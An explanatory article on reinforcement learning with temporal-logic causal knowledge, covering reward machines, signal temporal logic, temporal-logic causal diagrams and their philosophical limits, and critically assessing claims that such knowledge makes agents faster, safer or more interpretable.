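# Causal knowledge in temporal logic: does it make reinforcement-learning agents safer or more interpretable?

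## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and three meanings of "cause"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, such as "the light eventually turns green" or "the gate stays shut until the train has passed". Zhe Xu, an engineer at Arizona State University, leads a research programme that combines the two. Xu and colleagues use temporal-logic formulas to express what causes what in the agent's surroundings, and in what order. They either give the agent these formulas or have an algorithm find them. They report faster learning, and also describe the agents as easier to understand and less risky to train. These benefits need different kinds of evidence, and telling them apart requires some concepts from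 both fields.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

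Q-learning is a classic way of finding one. It keeps a table with a number q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step changes one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every entry starts at 0, and the only reward is 1 for stepping into an office, which ends the episode. The first time the agent steps in, the entry for that step rises to 0.5. The entry for the step before it stays at 0 until a later visit, when it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The reward's effect spreads backwards one step at a time, so a task whose only reward comes after a long chain of events takes many episodes to learn.

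An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out about the others. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the best-looking one. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, including the disastrous pairs. Trying these in a simulator uses computing time, but trying them on a real machine may destroy it. Paliwal, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams*, name "expensive and/or unsafe data collection" as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory.

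### From steps to named events

*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with walls and must bring either coffee or a soda to an office. The soda is behind a one-way door, and the only route from there to the office leads over a flower pot, which the agent must not knock over.

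The raw states of this world are grid cells. Describing a task by cell number, as in "first cell 14, then cell 3", is awkward, so the designer supplies a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which maps each step to the set of named events that hold in it. A run then produces a label sequence such as {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}, where ∅ marks a step with no named event. Everything that follows depends on this function, so if it misses the flower pot, no formula about flower pots can correct the omission.

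Formulas in linear temporal logic over finite runs (LTLf) describe label sequences. They combine event names using the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with a few operators for time.

| Operator | Reading | Everyday sentence |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | Tomorrow it rains. |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | The parcel will get here sooner or later. |
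| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | The cellar door stays shut. |
| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does come | The baby sleeps until the phone rings, and it does ring. |
| φ W ψ | as U, but ψ need not come | No dessert until the plate is empty, even if it never is. |

Finite runs have one quirk. At the last step there is no next step, so X φ is false there whatever φ may be.

### Formulas as automata, automata as memory

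Every LTLf formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the incoming label, and a subset of accepting states. A run satisfies the formula exactly when its label sequence leaves the automaton in an accepting state.

Corazza and colleagues express their knowledge about the soda as G(soda → (¬office W pot)), which means that whenever the agent gets the soda, it will not see the office before it sees the flower pot. An automaton with three states is enough to check this formula. It starts in "clear", and a soda moves it to "pending" unless the pot or the office appears in the same step. From "pending", the pot moves it back to "clear", while the office without the pot moves it to "broken", which it never leaves. "Clear" and "pending" are accepting states, and "broken"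 is a rejecting state. The sequence {soda}, ∅, {pot} therefore satisfies the formula, and {soda}, ∅, {office} does not.

The same device fixes a problem with plain Q-learning. An agent one cell from the office should go in if it has coffee and turn round if it doesn't, but a policy that looks only at the cell has to treat both cases alike. The Markov property fails because the reward depends on history. An automaton that tracks whether the agent has picked up coffee restores the property by letting the agent choose its action from the pair (cell, automaton state). Formally, this pairing is a product. When the environment moves from s to s′, the automaton moves from u to the state that its rule assigns to u and L(s, a, s′), and the result is an ordinary MDP over pairs. On a grid of 25 cells, a three-state automaton gives at most 75 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible histories.

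Past events can also change the effects of actions. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study environments in which a certain sequence of events permanently changes the transition probabilities. In one, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited particular gene sites in the right order, after which they tend to improve. Pairing works here too, provided the automaton tracks the right sequence.

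Toro Icarte and colleagues built their reward machine on this idea. It is an automaton in which each transition carries a reward. In the general version, a machine state supplies a reward function instead. Their example is an office with fragile decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent gets coffee, then moves to a second. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward. The task automaton of Paliwal and colleagues is simpler and gives a positive reward to exactly those runs that end in an accepting state.

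Because the learning algorithm can see the machine, it can compute what each real step would have earned from every other machine state and update the entries for those states too. Such machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, so they cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how often the agent has visited a cell.

### Signals, thresholds and margins

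Named events work well for describing a grid. Signal temporal logic (STL) directly handles numbers that change over time, such as a temperature or a distance. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators have time windows. For example, G[0,3](distance ≥ 0.5) means that the distance stays at 0.5 metres or more from step 0 to step 3.

When a formula compares numbers, robustness measures how much a run satisfies or violates it, which is more informative than true or false. *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2025) lists the rules for computing this score. For an inequality, the score is the margin by which it holds or fails. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

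Suppose a robot's distance from a wall over four steps is 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 metres. For G[0,3](distance ≥ 0.5), the margins are 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.1, so the robot satisfied the rule by ten centimetres. If the third reading had been 0.4, the robustness would have been −0.1. For F[0,3](distance ≥ 1.0), the original readings give margins of 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, and the robustness is the largest margin, 0.2. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, 0.1.

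Many researchers use robustness as the reward. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out two difficulties. First, the robustness score depends on a stretch of history, so the Markov property fails again. Second, a common repair is to treat the last several states as one, but the number of combined states grows fast. Five consecutive positions on a 25-cell grid give 25⁵ combinations, nearly ten million, if impossible ones are included. The paper instead derives an automaton with a clock from the formula and uses it to supply both the memory and the reward.

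They also warn that a policy can have a high expected robustness by scoring very high in a few runs and violating the specification in most. If one run in ten scores 10 and the other nine score −0.5, the mean is 0.55. A policy that scores 0.1 in every run has a lower mean but never violates the specification. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and report robustness alongside it.

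### A task, a rule and a fact

A temporal logic formula can express a task, a safety rule or a causal fact, and its syntax does not show which. In the coffee-and-soda grid, the task is to get a drink and then reach the office, F((coffee ∨ soda) ∧ F office). A safety rule is never to touch the flower pot, G ¬pot. The statement about the soda and the one-way door, G(soda → (¬office W pot)), is a causal fact. All three are LTLf formulas, and the product construction treats the automata built from them in the same way.

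They differ in what a violation would mean. The agent has failed if a run violates the task, while a violation of the safety rule means that something has broken, which the agent was able to break. No run can violate the causal fact as long as that fact is true, because it describes the walls and doors. Corazza and colleagues define causal knowledge this way in the 2024 paper, where it holds for an MDP if every label sequence that the MDP can produce satisfies the formula.

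Together, the three formulas imply that coffee is the agent's only choice, which none of them implies alone. Once the agent takes the soda, it cannot reach the office without first encountering the pot, which it must not touch, so it can no longer finish the job properly.

Mistakes in the task, the safety rule and the causal knowledge have different consequences. If the task is badly written, the agent learns to do the wrong thing well. If a safety rule is missing, the agent is free to cause damage. A false causal fact is harder to notice, because the agent may rule out a route that is actually open. When the designer includes the safety rule in the reward, as in the machine with the decorations, an ordinary learner finds out that decorations matter by stepping on some and not getting the reward.

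Papers do not always keep these meanings of "cause" separate. In a pedestrian-crossing experiment, Paliwal and colleagues use a causal specification with two parts. The first is a fact about the equipment, that the light will eventually turn on after someone presses the button. The second is that the agent crosses if and only if the light is on, and they explain that this part represents the agent's own policy. In a traffic experiment, Partovi Aria and Xu give the formula that a congested junction gets a green light within a set time, and describe it as a cause-and-effect relationship. But the agent controls the lights, and an untrained agent can leave the junction on red indefinitely, so the formula is a requirement on the controller rather than a fact about traffic.

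### Three meanings of "cause"

"Cause" varies in meaning just as much. In its weakest sense here, it means a regularity. Paliwal and colleagues draw causal diagrams, which are graphs with arrows between formulas, and translate an arrow from ψ to φ as G(ψ → φ), meaning that whenever ψ holds, φ holds. This formula is true even of a run in which ψ never holds, and it doesn't explain why φ should follow. Such a regularity is often sufficient for cutting exploration short. If every possible run from the soda to the office crosses the pot, the agent can skip that route without knowing about walls. The regularity is also stronger than a correlation found in logs, because it holds for every sequence of actions available to the agent. It does not cover outside changes, such as a caretaker moving the pot.

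*A Logic-Based Approach to Causal Discovery*, by Baharisangari, Ruan and colleagues, uses a statistical notion of cause similar to the regularity. It searches recorded time series for STL formulas and links them by transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. In its example, a drug stops a fever within two days once the patient has taken it for four days in a row. This kind of prediction doesn't show whether the drug stopped the fever, because the drug could also score well if doctors prescribed it mainly to patients who were already recovering.

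An intervention forces a variable to a value. For example, a pedestrian light may be green when people are waiting at the kerb, but bringing more people there will not change the light, whereas pressing the button will. The notation is do(φc) ⇝ φe, where φc is the cause formula and φe is the effect formula. In *Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Partovi Aria and Xu (2026) explain that the do operator forces the variables in the cause formula to values that satisfy it and overrides the default dynamics. This is the sense of "cause" used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work much of modern causal inference follows. Corazza and colleagues (2026) state that they do not use this sense. They use "cause" to mean a temporal pattern that changes how the environment behaves.

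A counterfactual concerns one particular run. In the grid used by Corazza and colleagues, the coffee machine malfunctions one time in ten, and good coffee gives a reward of 1 while bad coffee gives 0.1. The answer to the interventional question is the average reward when the agent is forced to choose coffee, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, ignoring discounting. Now suppose the agent got a bad cup on Tuesday, and we want to know whether the cup would have been good if the agent had arrived one step later. We can't work this out from the average. We need a model of the machine detailed enough to determine which of Tuesday's chance events would have happened anyway.

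Researchers in this field also use "counterfactual" more loosely. Toro Icarte and colleagues apply it to the extra updates that a reward machine allows, which are reliable because the machine's rules are known exactly. Partovi Aria and Xu apply it to traces made by altering the variables of a recorded run according to an intervention rule. These traces are only as reliable as the method used to predict the rest of the run.

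### What the programme promises

The US National Science Foundation supports Xu's work with a five-year award of about $550,000, according to Arizona State University's *Sparking an evolution in robotics* (2024). The award abstract on CPS-VO (2024), a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, states that learning systems rely on statistical correlation, which leads to incorrect decisions and "hinders the interpretability of learning". Xu's project poster, *Temporal Causal Reinforcement Learning and Control for Autonomous and Swarm Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), lists the expected gains as sampling efficiency (learning from fewer trials), transferability and scalability.

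Safety comes up in the university's account, where Xu sees possibilities for making autonomous vehicles and robots safer and more reliable. Xu's colleague Yi Ren explains the idea there with the example of a robot that can fetch coffee from room A or a soda from room B, but can't leave room B once it enters. With conventional learning, the robot tries both rooms and slowly gives up on the soda. With Xu's approach, Ren says, it rules out room B from the start.

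Partovi Aria and Xu make the fullest version of the claim in their 2025 paper, with gene therapy as the motivating example. An agent that knows which genetic changes depend on which others can limit itself to biologically valid changes. They write that this "not only mitigates risks but also reduces the search space", and that such agents can generalise to new situations and give interpretable explanations for their decisions.

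These statements conflate four outcomes. Learning speed is the number of steps or episodes an agent needs before its reward levels off, which a reward curve shows. Harm during exploration is the number and severity of bad events before that point, which have to be counted separately. Faster learning often reduces harm because the agent has less time to make mistakes, but an agent can learn quickly and still do harm. For example, a robot that walks into room B twice instead of two hundred times has learned much faster, but it has still ended up behind a locked door twice.

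Compliance of the final policy is another separate matter. It concerns how often the trained agent satisfies its specification, or whether the agent can violate it at all. An agent that breaks many flower pots in training may break none afterwards, while one with no violations in training may break a rule in the first situation that training did not contain. A shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions, can also make an agent look compliant when its own policy is not.

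Human understanding is the outcome least related to what a reward curve shows. It is a person's ability to predict what the agent will do, or to spot that the formula is wrong, after reading the formula or an explanation built from it.

It is easy to use evidence for one of these to support a claim about another. Partovi Aria and Xu's 2026 paper announces "faster learning and clearer, verifiable behavior", but its experiments compare success rates with those of two other learning methods, which gives evidence about speed and performance and hardly any about clarity. Paliwal and colleagues open with unsafe data collection and then measure how quickly reward converges. Corazza and colleagues are more careful in their 2024 paper. They contrast their work with a method for safe reinforcement learning and state that their own goal is efficient learning. Baharisangari and colleagues call STL formulas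 "human-interpretable" and cite an earlier paper by Baharisangari. To test that description directly, researchers could show people a formula and a run, ask whether the run satisfies the formula, and count the correct answers.

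## How causal knowledge is written as a temporal-logic diagram

Computer scientists were writing causal claims in temporal logic well before anyone gave such claims to a learning agent. In *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, Kleinberg and Mishra (2012) looked for causes in time-series data such as neuron firing, stock prices and gene activity. A claim like "gene A switches on gene B" is too imprecise for this work because it leaves out how long the switching takes and how often it fails.

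Their "leads to" formula fills both gaps. It joins two formulas f and g with a time window from r to s and a probability p:

AG [ f → F(≥ r, ≤ s; ≥ p) g ]

The A means "on every path". Whenever f holds, g becomes true between r and s time units later with probability at least p. With hours as the unit, a biologist could write that activity in one gene leads to activity in another after 2 to 5 hours with probability at least 0.8. An older version of the operator had no lower limit r, only an upper limit, so g counted even if it held at the same instant as f, and every event led to itself. Kleinberg and Mishra therefore require at least one time step between a cause and its effect.

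They call c a prima facie cause of e, a cause at first sight, if c can occur, c leads to e with probability at least p, and the overall probability of e is below p. Yellow fingers pass this test as a cause of lung cancer, because smoking stains the fingers and also causes cancer. To catch such cases, Kleinberg and Mishra take each other prima facie cause x of the same effect, compute

P(e | c ∧ x) − P(e | ¬c ∧ x)

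and average the results. Suppose lung cancer strikes 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, whatever the colour of their fingers. Among smokers, yellow fingers make a difference of 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Among people with yellow fingers, smoking makes a difference of 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. The yellow fingers drop out as spurious, and smoking stays.

### Nodes, arrows and certainty

Paliwal and colleagues kept the temporal formulas and dropped the probabilities. Their temporal-logic-based causal diagram (TL-CD) is a directed graph without cycles, so that nobody who follows the arrows can return to the starting point. Each node is an LTLf formula, and each arrow is a causal link that works with probability 1. The formula for a whole diagram turns each arrow into an "always, if … then" statement and joins these with "and":

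G(ψ₁ → φ₁) ∧ G(ψ₂ → φ₂) ∧ …

An arrow from p to F q means that whenever p holds, q holds at that moment or later. An arrow from p to G ¬q means that whenever p holds, q is false from then on.

Leaving probabilities out of the diagram also leaves out how long an effect is likely to take. In Paliwal and colleagues' simulated pedestrian crossing, the light has a 1% chance of turning on at each step after the agent presses the button. In Kleinberg and Mishra's notation, pressing the button leads to the light within 1 to 100 steps with probability 0.63, and within 1 to 300 steps with probability 0.95. The diagram has an arrow from "button" to F X light, which means that the light comes on at some later step, with no deadline or probability given. If a run stops 100 steps after the agent presses the button, there is more than a one in three chance that the light has not yet come on.

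The name "causal diagram" comes from Judea Pearl's work, but Pearl's diagrams are different from temporal-logic diagrams. Kleinberg's doctoral thesis describes Pearl's diagrams using the example of a firing squad. The nodes are variables, and each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents' values. The captain signals if the court orders it, riflemen A and B each fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them fires. To see what happens if A fires without an order, we replace A's function with "fires" and leave the others unchanged. The captain doesn't signal, B doesn't fire, and the prisoner dies.

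A TL-CD of the same scene could contain an arrow from "A fires" to "B fires", because on every normal run either both fire or neither does. It has no functions to replace, so we can't use it to work out what B does when A fires without an order. Unlike a single arrow between two of Pearl's variables, though, it can describe long patterns of events.

### The farmer's seed

The example that Paliwal and colleagues use to introduce their diagrams is a farmer who has one special seed and wants a tree. The farmer can plant the seed (p) and wait for a tree to grow (g), or sell the seed (s) and use the money to buy a tree (b). The diagram has two arrows:

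- p → X g: if the farmer plants the seed, a tree grows the next year.
- s → G ¬X b: if the farmer sells the seed, the farmer never buys a tree in any later year, because no tree is as cheap as a seed.

The diagram's formula is G(p → X g) ∧ G(s → G ¬X b). Because there is only one seed, an automaton with four states can check it.

| State | Accepting? | What the next label does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | p leads to "planted", s leads to "sold", and anything else changes nothing |
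| Planted | No | g leads back to "start", and a label without g leads to "broken" |
| Sold | Yes | b leads to "broken", and anything else changes nothing |
| Broken | No | Nothing leads out |

The run {p}, {g} ends in an accepting state. So does {s}, ∅, ∅, in which the farmer sells the seed and never gets a tree. The run {s}, ∅, {b} ends in "broken", so it can't happen if the diagram is true. "Planted" is also a rejecting state. Nothing impossible has happened in a run that stops there, but the run has ended before the tree was due, so X g is false.

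The arrows go one way only, so this automaton accepts the run ∅, {g}, in which a tree grows although nobody planted anything. It also accepts a run in which the farmer buys a tree without selling the seed. A designer who knows that trees grow only from planted seeds would need another arrow to express this.

### Earliest and latest times

Logic alone doesn't determine an arrow's direction. "If the farmer plants, a tree grows next year" is equivalent to "if no tree grows next year, the farmer isn't planting now", but the missing tree isn't a cause of the farmer's earlier decision. Any formula G(ψ → φ) is likewise equivalent to its contrapositive, G(¬φ → ¬ψ). Paliwal and colleagues therefore add a rule about timing.

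Each formula is assigned four times, counting the present step as 0: the earliest and latest steps at which it can turn out true, and the earliest and latest at which it can turn out false. For a plain event, all four times are 0. X adds 1 to each time, and "not" swaps the times for true with the times for false. G φ can turn out false as soon as φ can, but no finite number of steps can confirm it, so its other three times are infinite. F φ can turn out true as soon as φ can, and its other three times are infinite.

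| Formula | Earliest true | Latest true | Earliest false | Latest false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G ¬X b | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| F X light | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The rule requires both of the cause's latest times to be no later than either of the effect's earliest times. In other words, whether the cause has happened must be settled by the first step at which the effect could be settled. For planting, the cause's latest times are 0 and the effect's earliest times are 1, so the arrow p → X g passes. The sale also passes, because "never buys a tree later" can turn out false at step 1 at the earliest.

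Paliwal and colleagues give X p → q, in which "next p" causes q, as an example of an arrow that fails. Its cause has a latest time of 1 and its effect has an earliest time of 0, so tomorrow's event would cause today's. The reversed planting arrow, ¬X g → ¬p, has the same times and fails for the same reason.

A cause may last several steps as long as its length is limited. Taking a drug on four days in a row is d ∧ X d ∧ XX d ∧ XXX d, which has a latest time of 3, so the effect can't begin before step 3. In the gene-therapy environment that Corazza and colleagues studied in 2026, however, the cause is a sequence of four visits to gene sites with any number of steps in between. Its latest time is infinite, so the rule would not allow an arrow from it to "the symptoms ease at the next step". The effect wouldn't fit either, because an arrow can express only certainty, and after the right sequence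 the symptoms ease with probability 0.75 at each step.

The rule also allows ties, so an arrow p → q between two events in the same step passes with 0 on both sides, as does its contrapositive, ¬q → ¬p. Kleinberg and Mishra's minimum gap of one step would have excluded both.

### The barometer

Philosophers have long argued about whether coming earlier and always being followed by an effect is enough to make something a cause. David Hume is the best-known source of the idea that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) summarises this kind of theory as saying that a cause is close to its effect in space and time, that it comes first, and that every event of the cause's type is followed by an event of the effect's type. An arrow in a TL-CD also requires this regularity, but it allows cause and effect to occur at the same time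 and doesn't require them to be close, so the classic objection to Hume's theory applies to it too.

That objection uses the example of a barometer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes it, whenever the air pressure falls below a certain level, the mercury in a barometer drops, and shortly afterwards there is a storm. The corresponding arrow is drop → X storm. The cause's latest times are 0 and the effect's earliest times are 1, so the arrow satisfies the timing rule, and it is true of every day on record. But forcing the mercury down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, because the fall in air pressure causes both the drop and the storm.

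Paliwal and colleagues could reply that they require a diagram to be compatible with the environment. Their definition pairs the environment's states with the states of the diagram's automaton, and every pair the agent can reach must have some continuation that leads to an accepting state. Suppose the agent is a robot that can push the barometer's needle. When it pushes the needle on a fine day, no storm follows, and the automaton enters a rejecting state that it can never leave. The diagram is therefore incompatible with this environment, and the requirement rules out the barometer arrow.

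This is a stricter test than observing what usually happens, or even what one experimenter does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely sets the barometer's dial but checks the air pressure first and matches the dial to it. The dial and the storms stay correlated, so that experimenter's records would support the arrow. But compatibility covers every action the agent could take, including pushing the dial on a fine day, even if nobody has ever tried it.

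The reply works well for bans. It is weaker for promises, because a run can put off keeping a promise without ever breaking it. For example, G(coffee → F office) means that after getting coffee the agent eventually reaches the office. As long as the office stays within reach, some continuation always satisfies this formula, so the definition counts a diagram containing it as compatible. It does so even though the "effect" depends on the agent's choices, since the agent could walk in circles forever with its coffee.

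Corazza and colleagues closed this gap in their 2024 paper by requiring every possible label sequence to satisfy the formula, even one that stops early. Their soda formula meets this standard, since a run that stops before reaching the office hasn't violated it. The farmer's planting arrow does not, because a run can stop as soon as the seed is planted. Read literally, the stricter definition excludes the example that introduced the diagrams, along with any other formula that requires a later event if a run could end before that event happens.

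### Regularities that the agent cannot break

If the robot has no way of touching the barometer, every run satisfies drop → X storm, and the arrow is admissible under the definition of Paliwal and colleagues. This does no harm for this robot, which can safely treat the falling needle as a warning and head for shelter. But if someone replaces the barometer with a faulty one, or gives the robot an arm long enough to reach it, the arrow becomes false even though the weather behaves as before. This matters for Corazza and colleagues, who present their method partly as a way of moving a task to a new environment. The diagram has to be checked again there, and a diagram of regularities does not show which arrows will still hold.

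Other agents can produce the same effect. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, use causal diagrams to train several agents separately for a joint task. In one task, the first agent closes a leaking pipe and unlocks a door, in either order. The second goes through the door and powers up a generator, which is safe only if the pipe is closed. The first agent doesn't tell the second whether it has closed the pipe. If the first agent always happens to close the pipe before it unlocks the door, an open door means the generator is safe to power up, whatever the second agent does, but only until the first agent learns to act in a different order.

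An agent can infer a false causal link even from events it controls completely. *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and the patients recover because they expect to. If the agent's only relevant action is to hand over the pill openly, then "drug → recovery" holds on every run it can produce. To falsify the formula, it would need an action that separates the drug from the expectation, such as hiding the pill in food. An intervention in Pearl's sense avoids this problem by definition, because it changes only the drug variable and whatever the drug itself affects.

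Statistics may not show whether a regularity is causal. Kleinberg and Mishra's averaged test compares cases with and without the suspected cause while another factor stays fixed. If the barometer never fails, there are no days with low pressure and a steady needle, so there is nothing to compare. Kleinberg notes in her thesis that the philosopher Ellery Eells has the same condition, since he considers only background factors that sometimes occur with the suspected cause and sometimes without it. A TL-CD can express only regularities without exceptions, which are the hardest kind to check this way.

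In *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022) require a cause to come before its effect. They also require the effect to be more likely given the cause than it is overall, under every policy that can reach the cause. Checking only policies without memory is not enough to establish this. In one example, all of those policies meet the condition, but a policy that chooses differently on its second visit to a state violates it. Under that policy, the probability of the effect is 5/16 overall but only 1/4 given the cause.

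The definition is awkward for agents because when a policy brings about the cause with certainty, the effect's probability given the cause equals its overall probability, and the strict inequality fails. A button that the agent can always press therefore does not count as a cause of the light. The untouched barometer still counts as a cause, as long as its needle sometimes drops and sometimes doesn't.

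### The light and the pedestrian

Written as a formula, the two-part specification from the crossing experiment of Paliwal and colleagues is

G(button → F X light) ∧ G(light ↔ cross)

The first half passes the test with the robot and the needle because the pedestrian cannot prevent the light from turning on some time after someone presses the button. The second half, which describes the agent's own policy, would normally fail because a pedestrian can step into the road on red. It passes here because Paliwal and colleagues simplified the environment so that, once the agent has pressed the button, its only valid action is to wait while the light is off and to cross when it is on. If the agent had its ordinary moves back, it could violate the formula immediately, and the diagram would no longer be compatible.

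The second half also shows that the timing rule cannot determine the direction of causation between events in the same step. The arrows light → cross and ¬light → ¬cross translate into G(light ↔ cross), but so do cross → light and ¬cross → ¬light, which say that the pedestrian's crossing turns on the light. All four arrows satisfy the timing rule because they connect events in the same step. A reader can tell which direction is right from knowing how streets work, but not from the formula or the timing rule.

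A designer who mistook this diagram for a description of traffic lights could cause harm, because the formula assumes that stepping out on red, the dangerous event at a crossing, never happens. In the learning algorithm of Paliwal and colleagues, pressing the button already counts as success, because the diagram treats the rest as guaranteed. An agent free to walk anywhere would get full reward at the button, and training would stop there, before it ever had to wait for the light.

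## Using a causal diagram to shorten exploration

Ending an episode at the button makes sense only if the episode's outcome is already certain. Paliwal and colleagues find where this is true before training begins, by searching two automata together. The task automaton accepts the label sequences that earn a reward, and the causal automaton accepts those that the diagram allows. They then train the agent with a modified form of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues that updates the table entries for every machine state after each real step.

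### Certain and hopeless pairs

Both automata read the same labels, so every moment of an episode has a task state and a causal state. Starting from such a pair, the search lists that pair and every pair reachable from it through further labels. It discards those whose causal state is rejecting, because the diagram doesn't allow a run to end there, and checks the task states of the rest. If all of them are accepting, the starting pair is "causally accepting", and every continuation that fits the diagram earns the reward. If none are accepting, the starting pair is "causally rejecting", and no such continuation earns the reward, while if only some are accepting, the starting pair is neither.

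The farmer's task automaton has the states "start", "planted", "sold" and "tree", and only "tree" is accepting. It moves from "planted" to "tree" when a tree grows, and from "sold" to "tree" when the farmer buys one. The causal automaton has the state "broken" in place of "tree".

| Task state, causal state | Pairs that remain after the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| start, start | (start, start), (sold, sold), (tree, start), (tree, sold) | Neither |
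| planted, planted | (tree, start), (tree, sold) | Reward certain |
| sold, sold | (sold, sold) | Reward impossible |

The pair (tree, sold) is there because neither automaton rules out a sale after the tree has grown, even though the farmer's only seed is gone by then.

From each pair, the search follows at most 2ⁿ × (number of task states) × (number of causal states) transitions, where n is the number of named events. The farmer example has four events, so the limit is 16 × 4 × 4 = 256. Twenty events would give over a million possible labels, which could make the search slow, but the agent takes no steps in the environment during the search.

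### The farmer's episode

At each training step, the agent takes an action chosen from the table for the current task state, and both automata read the resulting label. If the new pair is causally accepting, the algorithm sets the cumulative reward R′ to 1. If the pair is causally rejecting, it sets R′ to 0. In all other cases, R′ is 1 if the new task state is accepting and 0 if not. The algorithm then updates the table with the reward r = R′ − R, where R is the cumulative reward before the step, and ends the episode if the pair was causally accepting or rejecting.

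Suppose again that the learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and every table entry starts at 0. Without the diagram, the entry for planting stays at 0 in the first episode and rises to 0.225 in the second. With the diagram, the agent receives the reward as soon as it plants, so the entry rises to 0.5 in the first episode.

Selling the seed earns 0 and ends the episode. If an episode would otherwise last fifty years, ending it early saves the farmer 49 years of looking for a tree that costs no more than a seed. The entry for selling stays at its initial value of 0, so the farmer saves time but doesn't learn to avoid selling.

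### Rewards that come too soon

Paliwal and colleagues write that their algorithm inherits QRM's optimality, because the predicted reward is the one that any continuation would have earned. They don't prove this, and it can fail when later rewards count for less. Imagine a pedestrian who can press the button at a crossing five steps away or walk to a footbridge twenty steps away, with a discount factor of 0.99. After the button, the light comes on with probability 0.01 at each step. A reward of 1 that arrives with the light is worth, on average,

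0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

at the moment of pressing. Discounted over the five steps to the button, that makes about 0.47, while the footbridge is worth about 0.82. But the algorithm gives the full reward at the button, so it values the button at about 0.95 and sends the pedestrian to wait at the light.

Time limits cause a similar error. Paliwal and colleagues point out that their predictions assume episodes of unlimited length, so they may differ from the reward in an episode that times out. In their 2025 work on training several agents, Corazza and colleagues write that the method "lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees".

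### Best case and worst case

The 2024 method of Corazza and colleagues comes with a proof and also handles tasks whose outcome is partly random. It uses a probabilistic reward machine, in which one label can lead to different machine states with fixed probabilities. In the coffee-or-soda office, where one cup of coffee in ten is bad, the label "coffee" leads to either a good-coffee state or a bad-coffee state. Taking soda to the office always earns 1, while coffee earns only 0.91 on average. The machine doesn't include walls or flower pots, so soda is the better choice based on the machine's rewards and probabilities alone.

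The diagram for this office has two arrows, the soda rule and pot → G ¬office. The second holds because an agent that enters the pot's cell can never leave it. Without this arrow, the diagram would still allow the sequence soda, pot, office, and the soda would keep its full value.

The algorithm forms the product of the reward machine and the causal automaton. The product gives the same rewards as the original machine, except that any transition into the causal automaton's "broken" state gives a penalty m:

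m = −1 − max |r| − max v*(u)

The first maximum is the largest absolute reward in the machine. The second is the highest v*(u) of any machine state u, where v*(u) is the expected discounted reward from u if the most favourable labels follow, whether or not the grid can produce them. Both maxima are 1 in this office, so m = −3.

The algorithm then computes a best-case and a worst-case value for each state of the product, again without taking a step in the environment. For the best case, it finds the highest value using the rewards as they are. For the worst case, it flips the sign of every reward except m and finds the highest value again. Because m is negative in both calculations and larger in size than anything the agent could gain, neither calculation ever selects a transition that the diagram rules out.

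Once the agent has the soda, the office would bring a penalty of 3 and everything else brings 0. The best and worst cases are therefore both 0. Nothing the agent does from here can change its reward, so the algorithm makes this a terminal state and ends the episode as soon as the agent picks up the soda. When the agent has good coffee, the best case is 1, so the episode continues. If the agent carries its coffee through the one-way door and comes across the soda, the best and worst cases both drop to 0 and the episode ends.

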